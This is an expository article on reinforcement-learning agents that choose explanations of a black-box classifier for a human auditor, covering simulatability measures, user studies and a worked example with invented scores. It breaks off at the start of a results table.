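# Reinforcement learning agents that explain a black-box model to a human auditor

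## What is an explanation agent, and what does an auditor want from it?

An explanation agent is a program that shows a person a series of explanations of how another program makes its predictions, choosing each one based on the person's answers so far. Its purpose is to make the person's understanding of the other program match how that program really behaves. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes explanation agents in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

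A case from medicine shows why someone might want such a program. In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and examined them. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The training X-rays of infected patients came from scientific publications and various websites, while those of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources also separated the infected from the uninfected. The networks had learned to use such differences, including the style of the small markers that label the patient's left or right side.

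Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist to check a classifier of this kind before anyone relies on it. She needs to know which images will make the classifier output "COVID-19", including those where that output is wrong, and what in the image the output depends on. An accuracy figure is of little help here. Even a test at a second hospital can miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between infected and uninfected patients in both of their datasets. An overall score can also hide differences in performance between groups of patients. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia classifier that performed modestly but consistently better on male patients.

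Newer classifiers have the same weakness. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to add one disease at a time to X-rays that had shown no abnormality. All four existing models it tested then tended to raise their predictions for other diseases too. Part of that rise may be legitimate, since the editor often enlarged the heart when the prompt named a different condition, but it is hard to see why fluid in the lungs should raise the predicted probability of a hernia.

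The radiologist's medical knowledge can even make her worse at predicting the classifier's output. If she always names the correct diagnosis, she will mispredict the classifier every time it errs. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes a related point about counterfactual images, which are inputs altered to change the output. The most informative counterfactual for auditing is a close variant of the original that the classifier itself puts in the other class, even if it is not the most realistic picture of the disease.

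The predictive model is the trained system whose outputs need explaining, here the X-ray classifier. It is a black box when its inner workings are unavailable or unreadable. The auditor is the person who receives explanations in order to judge the predictive model, and her mental model is her internal picture of how it behaves. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) say that a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour, and a very good one lets her predict it. Researchers call the accuracy of such predictions simulatability.

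An explanation agent cannot observe an auditor's mental model directly and has only the auditor's answers and ratings to go on. Researchers who study mental models are in much the same position. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that few studies had looked at mental models directly, and that those relied on self-reports or on interviews after the experiment. Others used indirect measures, such as tests of specific knowledge or ratings of mental workload. Yeung and colleagues use the term "mental model" for the auditor's answers and ratings themselves. This definition is convenient for writing a program, but it obscures the fact that two auditors can give identical answers for different reasons and then disagree about the next image.

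### Saliency maps and prototypes

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output, usually by laying colour over them. It shows how much the output changes when each part changes, so Anderson and colleagues were a little misleading when they told their participants that it was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". Their method alters one part of the input, runs the model again and gives that part a brighter colour the more the output differs. Other methods, including the one that Yeung and colleagues used, work backwards from the output through the network's layers, dividing the score among the pixels.

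In the COVID-19 case, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Such a map shows where something influenced the prediction, but not what the influence was. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that saliency maps rarely separate the causes of a prediction from features that merely accompany them in the data. The maps alone gave little more than grounds for suspicion, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, while swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

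A prototype is a typical example. For the X-ray classifier, the radiologist might see three images that are representative of those it labels "COVID-19", and she would have to work out what they have in common. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) uses "prototype" differently, to mean a composite picture in which each pixel takes the median value across all training images of a class. As explanations, participants saw three real training images that resembled this composite in the regions that mattered most, but not the composite itself.

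That experiment gives some reason to think typical examples are useful. Ninety-eight lay people judged whether a classifier had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. One group saw typical examples of the class the classifier had chosen, and the other saw the training images that the network represented as most similar to the input. On a five-point scale of correctness, the group with typical examples rated the classifier's mistakes 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Ratings of its correct answers barely differed, at 4.33 and 4.35. So typical examples made errors somewhat easier to spot without making people more suspicious of the classifier's correct answers. But the participants only judged whether an output was right, while an explanation agent tries to teach the harder task of predicting what the classifier would do with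 a new image.

Explanations don't reliably help with this. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that the effects vary with the setting and sometimes run counter to people's actual performance. In one image-classification study, implausible explanations led participants to underestimate the system's accuracy. The effect may therefore depend heavily on which explanation a person sees and when.

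### Why explaining is a sequence of choices

Suppose the radiologist has seen some saliency maps and now predicts the classifier's outputs on a dozen X-rays. She does well on infected patients whom the classifier detects but badly on its false alarms. More maps of correct detections would teach her little, whereas a map of a false alarm might show her the side marker's influence. If she had made different mistakes, a different explanation would have been better. Each choice of explanation therefore depends on her last answers and also changes her next ones.

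This is roughly how people explain things to one another. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research in philosophy and psychology and concluded that explanation is social. The explainer transfers knowledge through a conversation or other interaction, and fits it to what he thinks the listener believes. Explanation is also selective, since people rarely expect a complete list of causes and usually settle for one or two. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that explainer and listener may need several rounds to clear up a confusion. Yeung and colleagues also give a practical reason, which is that no auditor has time to study every explanation that every available method can produce.

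*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) implements this picture in a working program, though the program explains the board game Quarto rather than a predictive model. After each piece of feedback, it updates its estimates of the listener's understanding, expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to speak up, then chooses what to say next. In tests with five simulated listeners, it arrived at distinct strategies for different listeners. The evaluation shows that the program adapts, but because no people took part, we don't know whether adapting helps them.

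Choosing explanations one at a time is worthwhile only if different things confuse different auditors and the agent can tell from their answers what confuses them. If the same false alarms confused every radiologist, a fixed list of explanations in a sensible order would work just as well.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes its subject as a class of methods for making sequences of decisions. An agent acts on an environment, observes the response and acts again. In the radiologist's case, the agent is the program that selects explanations and the environment is a person, which is somewhat unusual.

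The state is the information the agent uses to choose an explanation, such as the radiologist's latest scores on each type of image and her rating of the last explanation. The action is the explanation it shows, for instance saliency maps of three false alarms. The reward is a number the agent receives after the action, which could be how many of the classifier's outputs she then predicts correctly. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state, such as "Show saliency maps for the type of image on which she scored worst." A programmer can write such a rule by hand, or a learning algorithm can find one by trying actions and tracking the rewards.

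The true state is the radiologist's mental model, but the agent has only indirect evidence of it. This makes the problem partially observable, which Murphy compares to finding the way through a maze when only the stretch directly ahead is visible. Yeung and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the measured scores and ratings fully represent the mental model.

An agent may also have to weigh reward now against reward later. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets the exchange rate. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards after successive explanations, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

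r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of γ can change which explanation the agent shows. In an invented example, a saliency map would bring the radiologist to 8 correct predictions out of 12 in both this round and the next, while a set of prototypes would bring her to 7 in this round and 10 in the next, once she had absorbed the typical cases. With γ at 0, the agent compares 8 with 7 and shows the saliency map. With γ at 0.9, it compares 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2 with 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 16 and shows the prototypes. Its preference switches at γ = 0.5. Murphy calls an agent with γ at 0 "myopic" because it considers only the immediate reward.

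A bandit is a simpler kind of problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to try them to learn which one pays best. In a contextual bandit, the agent gets some relevant information before each choice. For example, an advertising system can use the web page a visitor is reading to select an advertisement. The choice affects the reward but not what the agent faces next. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this property to distinguish bandits from reinforcement learning proper, where the state changes in response to the learner's actions.

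A contextual bandit would describe the problem adequately if each radiologist received a single explanation. It fits badly when the same radiologist receives five in a row, because each explanation changes the understanding she brings to the next. An agent with γ set to 0 still acts as if it faced a contextual bandit. Yeung and colleagues used this setting in their experiments, so their agent responded to what people had just answered but did not plan ahead.

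### A larger field with a similar name

An explanation agent explains a predictive model, which may have nothing to do with reinforcement learning. The X-ray classifiers, for example, learned from labelled images. The term "explainable reinforcement learning" usually refers to a different problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and defines the field's aim as explaining the actions of an agent that has learned by reinforcement learning.

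In an experiment from this larger field, Anderson and colleagues had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game and predict which target it would attack. Participants saw saliency maps, bars showing the agent's predicted future score for each option, both, or neither. When they later described how the agent worked, only those who had seen both did significantly better than those who had seen neither. Like the work on explanation agents, the study was concerned with people's mental models, but everyone in a group received the same kinds of explanation throughout, with no adaptation to the individual.

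### Where the "human auditor" comes from

*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes Yeung and colleagues' work as training an agent to explain a black-box model's predictions to "a human auditor", with a reward for making the person's mental model match the predictive model. Yeung and colleagues call this person the "explainee". Reddy, Levine and Dragan were distinguishing related research from their own project, which helps people with control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft.

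This describes the aim well but overstates what the experiments did. Yeung and colleagues wrote the agent's policies in advance and left training to future work. Lay people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played the role of auditor. The classifier they studied distinguished two cursive Japanese characters, a task the researchers chose because most participants would have no experience of it. A radiologist in the same role would already have firm views about what an X-ray shows, and she might learn from explanations quite differently.

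## How can we tell whether an auditor's mental model matches the predictive model?

The usual method is to have the auditor guess the model's outputs and count how often she is right. Suppose there are n test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's output on input xᵢ, and gᵢ is the auditor's guess at that output. Her simulatability score is

S = (number of inputs for which gᵢ = f(xᵢ)) ÷ n

The formula for S does not use the true label, yᵢ, so a radiologist who correctly predicts one of the classifier's false alarms raises S. S is easy to confuse with two scores that do use yᵢ. The model's accuracy is the share of inputs for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and the auditor's own accuracy is the share for which her diagnosis equals yᵢ.

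If the output is a number, a person's guess will rarely match it exactly, so researchers measure how far off the guess is. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) does this with an AI that predicts house prices.

The question participants are asked matters as much as the formula. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) showed 33 people four explanations of the same bird photograph, each for a different species, and asked them to pick the one for the true species. With the researchers' own explanation method, participants picked the true species 43.4% of the time and the species the classifier had predicted 51.5% of the time. The researchers report the 51.5% as simulatability, but they never asked participants to predict the classifier's output. Participants may just have found the explanation for the predicted species the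 most convincing.

### Why a test needs many of the model's mistakes

Yeung and colleagues studied a classifier of Japanese characters that was 85% accurate. Someone who reads Japanese could ignore the classifier, give the true label every time, and still agree with it on about 85 of 100 ordinary images. Her S would be about 0.85, even though she had learned nothing about the classifier.

Yeung and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their twelve test images according to the classifier's results. If we call one of the two characters "positive", the set contained three true positives, three true negatives, three false positives (the classifier wrongly output "positive") and three false negatives (it wrongly output "negative"). The same reader of Japanese now agrees with the classifier only on the six images it gets right, so S falls to 0.5. Someone who answered "positive" every time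 would also score 0.5.

A balanced set also makes understanding easier to detect. Suppose an auditor correctly predicts 90% of the classifier's right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. On ordinary images she scores 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.885, only 3.5 points more than the person who ignores the classifier. On a balanced set she scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, which is 35 points more. Drawing twelve images at random would not give a balanced set, because they would contain about two errors on average. However, a score on a balanced set does not estimate how often the auditor would predict the classifier correctly in everyday use. That estimate requires weighting her results by the classifier's ordinary error rate, as in the first calculation.

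Even on a balanced test, people can beat chance without any explanation, because a few examples of a model's behaviour already teach them something. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that participants who had seen no explanations correctly predicted 62.67% of one model's outputs and 70.74% of another's. If a group scores 70% after reading explanations, the explanations may have contributed nothing. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference:

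gain = S with explanations − S without them

The score without explanations can come from testing the same people earlier or from a separate group. Testing the same people twice takes fewer participants, but they may improve through practice. Using a separate group avoids this problem.

### Forward and counterfactual tests

In a forward test, the auditor predicts the model's output on a new input. In a counterfactual test, she sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output after the input is changed. For the radiologist, a forward test would use another patient's X-ray, while a counterfactual test might use the same X-ray with the side marker swapped. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to compare explanations by language models. These tests suit an auditor who wants to know what an output depends on.

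Designers of forward tests must decide when to show the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines forward simulation as predicting the output from the input and its explanation together. But some explanations reveal the output. LIME, which approximates a model near one input by adding up weighted features, comes with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. Participants could not look back at the explained examples during the test, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. A low forward score may therefore reflect poor memory as well as a poor explanation.

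The counterfactual test puts less strain on memory, since the explanation stays in view, but people are tempted to repeat the original output. Hase and Bansal chose the changed inputs so that the output stayed the same half the time. In one example, the model classed the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. A program replaced a few words, turning "sucks" into "bothers", and participants had to say whether the model would still class the review as positive. The model did, and three of six answers were right before participants saw an explanation, compared with five of six afterwards. LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the important positive words, and both remained in the edited review.

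The program's edits often produced sentences that no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal defend them by arguing that a model produces some output for any input and that all of its behaviour is of interest. That is reasonable for an auditor looking for hidden weaknesses, but less so for one who wants to know what the model will predict for next week's patients.

### What satisfaction and trust can miss

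It is much quicker to ask people whether they liked an explanation. In *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a program learns to explain image recognition through dialogue, and participants rated explanations from 0 to 9 on qualities such as usefulness and sufficiency. Such ratings may show whether an explanation is too long or confusing to use, but they don't show whether the auditor can predict the model. A clear but false account of the model could earn high ratings. *Perceived System Predictability*, which develops a questionnaire on how predictable a system seems to its users, also warns that people's impressions of explanations need not match the benefit they get.

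A statement such as "I trust this classifier" also gives one level of trust for all inputs, even though the radiologist should trust the classifier on some X-rays and distrust it on others. Akula and colleagues measure this with two ratios. Let C be the set of images the model gets right and W the set it gets wrong.

Justified positive trust = (images in C that the auditor expects the model to get right) ÷ (all images in C)

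Justified negative trust = (images in W that the auditor expects the model to get wrong) ÷ (all images in W)

Someone who trusts the model on every image scores 1 for positive trust and 0 for negative trust. In the full formulas, Akula and colleagues apply the ratios to the body parts that a vision system detects in an image. They also define a combined measure, "reliance", which increases with the sum of positive and negative trust.

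If there are only two possible outputs and the auditor knows the true label, expecting an error is the same as guessing the other label. Her simulatability score then follows directly from the trust scores, where p is the model's accuracy on the test set:

S = p × (justified positive trust) + (1 − p) × (justified negative trust)

On a balanced set, S is the plain average. The equation fails when the auditor doesn't know the true label, since she may predict an output correctly without realising that it is a mistake. It also fails with many classes, where she may predict that the model will be wrong but not which wrong label it will give.

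Average accuracy can hide a failure to catch wrong predictions. In a second task, Tomczyk and colleagues' participants looked at an explanation and judged whether the classifier had identified the bird correctly, without seeing which species it had named. With a method called PDiscoFormer, they accepted 77.6% of the correct predictions but rejected only 24.0% of the wrong ones, for an average of 50.8%, which is about chance. They had said "correct" about three-quarters of the time, whether or not the classifier was right. With Grad-CAM, a type of saliency map, they rejected 57.1% of the wrong predictions and averaged 64.6%. For a radiologist checking a classifier before her hospital relies on it, the rejection rate matters more than the average, and a general rating of trust would not reveal it.

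### What people gained from explanations

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some returned for a second test, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both tests contained equal numbers of the four kinds of result, and a screening test checked that participants understood this.

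In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then reread the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again on the same new inputs. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. Besides LIME, they used Anchor, which finds a few features that, when held fixed, almost guarantee the output. A decision boundary explanation edits the input step by step until the output flips. A prototype explanation shows the typical example most similar to the input, and the composite explanation combines the other four. The table gives the change in percentage points after people saw explanations. The first two columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

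| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Of these changes, only LIME's 11.25 points on the income data and the prototypes' 9.53 points in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Twenty comparisons at the usual threshold would produce about one such result by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error were also wide, from about 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may have helped without the experiment detecting it. The participants who saw prototypes were predicting a different classifier, which decides by comparing inputs with prototypes, so their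 gain is weak evidence of how well prototypes would explain an existing black box.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations. In the forward test, though, people also read the same examples a second time, which might have helped by itself. A group that reread the examples without explanations would have shown whether it did.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test on a language model's explanations of its own answers. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained each answer. Twenty-eight volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth told them to guess what the "robot" would say and to set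 aside their own opinion.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. This could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points if the answers were independent.

The way Hong and Roth wrote the related questions affected the scores far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the new question changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time, worse than guessing, when it introduced an imaginary condition ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…"). Explanations changed the scores by −2 to +6 points, depending on the type of question. Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led someone to abandon a correct guess.

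Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two language models acting as judges, which seemed to benefit much more than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could reply that they were unable to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

In one typical condition, the weaker judge attempted 56.6% of the questions without explanations and 91.4% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%, so roughly nine-tenths of its 33-point gain came from attempting more questions. Its gain is therefore not comparable with the 2 points that people gained. The language-model judge's predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions that both answered.

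Röber and colleagues ran a larger experiment, assigning 236 people to four groups, including a separate group that saw no explanations. Another group saw scores for how much each feature of a house mattered to the AI's prediction. The other two saw counterfactuals, which are changes to the house that would have altered the prediction. One of these groups saw a single example, and the other saw a range of values. Participants first practiced with the AI's predictions in view, then saw only the details of new houses and guessed what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than any other.

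The paper nevertheless concludes that ranges improve "model understanding", because people who saw ranges estimated the true price more accurately while the AI's prediction was on the screen. This measures accuracy on the task with an AI's help, which can improve even if simulatability does not.

An auditor's mental model may be wrong because the explanations are inaccurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how accurate the explanations were. Two hundred people predicted how a simulated AI would classify irregular curves. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap showed where to look. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered all or only part of the right stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants correctly predicted 69.0% of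 the AI's outputs when the heatmap covered the whole stretch, 62.5% when it covered 85%, 54.4% when it covered 70% and 52.5% when it covered 55%. Guessing would give 50%.

So inaccurate explanations do real harm, but accurate ones don't guarantee a correct mental model. With a perfectly placed heatmap, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, while others stayed close to chance. Some of those 23 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much better people do with one than without. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the test could not show whether people would have foreseen one.

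*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a preliminary study by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), focused on a model's errors. The researchers deliberately weakened a model that predicts bicycle rentals, so that it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two people studied plots of how each feature affected the model's output and later answered multiple-choice questions from memory. They got about 48% right on how the model behaved, where guessing would give 20%, and about 33% right on where its errors lay, where guessing would give 17%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 35% of the questions about behaviour and 20% of those about errors. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a written guide. No group answered without having seen the plots, so common sense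 about cycling may account for part of the participants' success.

### Did people's ratings track their scores?

People's ratings of explanations mostly did not track how accurately they could predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, they estimate that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. These ranges are consistent with a modest link but give no evidence of one. The composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve accuracy.

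The confidence of Hong and Roth's participants rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy barely changed. Röber and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour, where people who had seen ranges were more willing to let the AI estimate a price for them but were no better at predicting its estimates.

Baer and colleagues' results suggest that ratings might be informative mainly when the heatmap is perfectly placed. In that condition, the correlation between ratings and prediction scores was between 0.28 and 0.43. It was mostly near zero otherwise, and at most 0.24 across all four groups. Among people whose heatmap covered only 55% of the right stretch, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though as a group they predicted it little better than chance. An explanation agent that treated such answers as evidence of understanding would have no reason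 to change what it was showing them.

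## How does the agent choose the next explanation, and did this help people?

Yeung and colleagues' agent relies mainly on test scores. It finds the kind of case that the auditor predicts worst and shows her an explanation for a case of that kind. One version also uses her satisfaction ratings, but only to decide between saliency maps and prototypes.

In each round, the agent shows the auditor an explanation. She says how satisfied she is with it, then predicts the classifier's outputs on twelve test images. The agent uses these answers to choose the next explanation.

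The state consists of five numbers. One is the auditor's satisfaction with the previous explanation. The other four are "local" simulatability scores for true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Each counts how many of the model's outputs she predicted correctly out of three. The action is the explanation the agent shows. The reward is the sum of the four local scores after she sees it, so it runs from 0 to 12 and does not include her satisfaction.

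### What the equations ask for

Yeung and colleagues start from a quantity they call contextual interpretability. If f is the predictive model, a is an explanation and s is the auditor's current mental model, the agent should choose the explanation with the highest value of

p(f, a | s) = p(f | a, s) × p(a | s)

The factor p(f | a, s) represents how well the auditor understands the model once she has the explanation, and p(a | s) represents how well she understands the explanation itself. Multiplying them captures the idea that an informative explanation doesn't help someone who can't read it. With invented numbers, a saliency map might score 0.9 for what it could reveal about the model but only 0.3 for how well this auditor can read it, for a product of 0.27. A set of prototypes with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 has a product of 0.48, so the agent should show the prototypes.

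The same quantity can also be split another way:

p(f, a | s) = p(a | f, s) × p(f | s)

Here p(f | s) is how well the auditor understands the model before she gets a new explanation. It is the same whichever explanation the agent picks, so the agent needs to compare only the values of p(a | f, s).

These expressions are hard to take literally as probabilities. The values of p(a | s) for all the available explanations would have to add up to 1, so a new explanation could only get a value above 0 if the values of some others fell. But adding a saliency map to the available explanations doesn't make a set of prototypes harder to understand. The model f is also a fixed network, so it is unclear what uncertain event "the probability of f" would refer to. The notation makes more sense as shorthand for a score between 0 and 1.

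In practice, the agent does not calculate either factor. The paper equates p(f, a | s) with the expected immediate reward, then uses the number of correct predictions as the reward. Dividing that number by 12 would put it on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which explanation does best. However, a single count cannot show which factor caused a poor result. If the radiologist gets 5 out of 12 after seeing some saliency maps, she may not have understood them, or she may have understood them but learned nothing useful.

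The second part of the objective concerns later rounds. Let μ be the policy, r the next reward and s′ the auditor's state after the explanation. The value of showing explanation a now and leaving all later choices to μ is

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))]

where E means the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Replacing the Q on the right with its own definition, again and again, produces the discounted sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … introduced earlier. The best policy is the one that makes Q as high as possible.

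These equations don't specify how to measure the mental model, what counts as an explanation, or where the policy comes from. The policy could be a trained neural network or a simple hand-written rule. For their experiments, Yeung and colleagues set γ to 0, which reduces Q to the expected next reward, and wrote the rules themselves.

### From the equations to a simple rule

The rule has three versions. The saliency map policy finds the lowest of the four local scores and shows saliency maps for that kind of case. The prototype policy does the same with prototypes. The combined policy also starts from the lowest local score, but chooses whichever type of explanation the auditor has rated higher on average.

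Even with γ at 0, the rule may not choose the explanation with the highest expected next reward. Suppose the radiologist correctly predicts none of the three infections that the classifier misses and one of the three true negatives. If the missed infections have nothing visible in common, explaining them might leave her score at 0, while explaining the true negatives might raise it from 1 to 3. An agent that maximised expected reward would explain the true negatives, but the rule selects the missed infections because it does not estimate what each explanation would achieve. Yeung and colleagues describe their aim as raising the lowest local score, partly to keep people participating, and this can conflict with raising the total.

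Research on learning gives some support for starting with a person's mistakes. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian et al., 2023) cites studies in which people learned well from errors when they received the right answer with an explanation, especially if they had been confident in their wrong answer. Participants here, however, never found out which of their predictions were wrong, so they could see an explanation of false positives without realising that they had misjudged false positives.

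The rule also has to identify the auditor's weakest kind of case from only three images of each kind. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of correctly predicting each true positive but only a 50% chance, the same as guessing, on each false positive. If her answers are independent, the false positives will get the lower score about 65% of the time, tie about 25% of the time, and get the higher score about 10% of the time. With four kinds to compare, the agent will often explain something the auditor already understands fairly well. More test images would make the scores more reliable, but the auditor would have to answer more questions in every round.

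Choosing between saliency maps and prototypes by how satisfied people are raises a different problem, because satisfaction ratings in the experiments described earlier mostly didn't match how well people predicted a model. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of choice directly in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Their participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city, with advice that was wrong about 30% of the time. The advice came with an explanation, which was a sentence, a map of important image features or a decision tree.

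In the first study, with 30 people, sentences were the most popular form and led to the fewest mistakes, but individuals did not always prefer the form they performed best with. In a second study, a program that balanced each person's preferences against their performance led to fewer mistakes than one that only followed preferences. These participants were judging advice, and the researchers had written the explanations by hand and put telltale signs in the bad ones, so the result may not apply to predicting a classifier's outputs. Still, it suggests that an agent should track which type of explanation improves the auditor's scores as well as which type she likes. The combined policy has these scores but doesn't use them to choose the type.

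The combined policy also needs information beyond the five numbers in the state. The state includes the auditor's satisfaction with only the last explanation, while the rule compares her average ratings over all the earlier rounds. Keeping a record of those ratings is easy.

### Three rounds with invented scores

Suppose the radiologist from earlier uses the combined policy to learn about the COVID-19 classifier. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed infection. The scores below and the five-point satisfaction scale are invented. The paper does not specify how the agent handles types of explanation that nobody has rated yet, so in this example it tries each type once before comparing ratings.

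| Round | Explanation shown | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives | Total | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | – |
| 1 | Saliency maps of false positives | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | Prototypes of false negatives | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Prototypes of false negatives | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

At baseline, the auditor mispredicts every false alarm, so the agent explains false alarms. It has no ratings yet and happens to start with saliency maps. They draw her attention to the side markers, and she now predicts two of the three false alarms. But she finds the maps ugly and rates them 2.

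The false negatives now have the lowest score. The agent hasn't tried prototypes yet, so it shows her three typical missed infections. She likes these better and gives them a 4, but she still predicts only one false negative. Her total stays at 8, because she gains a true negative and loses a true positive.

In round 3, she still does worst on the false negatives and prototypes have the higher average rating, so the agent shows her the same prototypes again. Her total rises to 9, but the gain does not come from the false negatives, and she is less satisfied. Prototypes now average 3.5 against 2 for saliency maps, so in round 4 she will see the same three images for the third time.

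The rule keeps choosing an explanation that isn't working. It will switch only if another local score falls below the false-negative score, if the false-negative score improves, or if her average rating of prototypes drops below 2. It also stopped showing saliency maps because she didn't enjoy them, although her biggest improvement came after them. An agent choosing at random would have had only a one-in-eight chance of repeating the round 2 explanation in round 3.

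A learning agent could in principle learn from interacting with many auditors that repeating this explanation rarely helps. A programmer could also fix this by hand, for instance by preventing the agent from showing the same explanation twice in a row.

### The experiment

Yeung and colleagues tested the three policies in separate online experiments. The Japanese character classifier was a small neural network that distinguished あ (pronounced "a") from め ("me"), which look alike in cursive, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. It was 85% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each character. Participants first reported which languages they could read. The instructions called the characters "moon" and "sun" symbols to make participants less likely to draw on knowledge of Japanese.

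There were eight explanations, one set of saliency maps and one set of prototypes for each of the four kinds of result. Each explanation covered three images chosen to represent that kind of result. For false positives, the researchers chose the images on which the classifier's error was largest. These images may show most clearly what can go wrong, but they are also the most extreme, so someone who has studied them may still fail to predict a borderline mistake.

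The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States. All were fluent in English and had a good record on earlier tasks. Before the experiment, they saw examples of four types of explanation applied to ordinary photographs and had to answer questions about what the explanations meant. This screened out people who were guessing or who didn't understand what a saliency map was. Across the three experiments, 488 people took part, though some did not finish.

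In a baseline round, every participant saw one example image of each character and no explanation, then took the twelve-image test. Five rounds followed, each with an explanation, a question about satisfaction and the same test. In each experiment, the researchers compared the policy with an agent that picked at random from the same explanations.

Every participant saw the same twelve test images in every round, so a rise in someone's score can't come from an easier set of images. But the experiment shows only how well people predicted the classifier on those twelve images.

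### What happened to people's scores

Scores rose after the first explanation in all three experiments, whether the policy chose it or it was picked at random. The later rounds differed, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Explanations available | Policy compared with random selection | Scores over the five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
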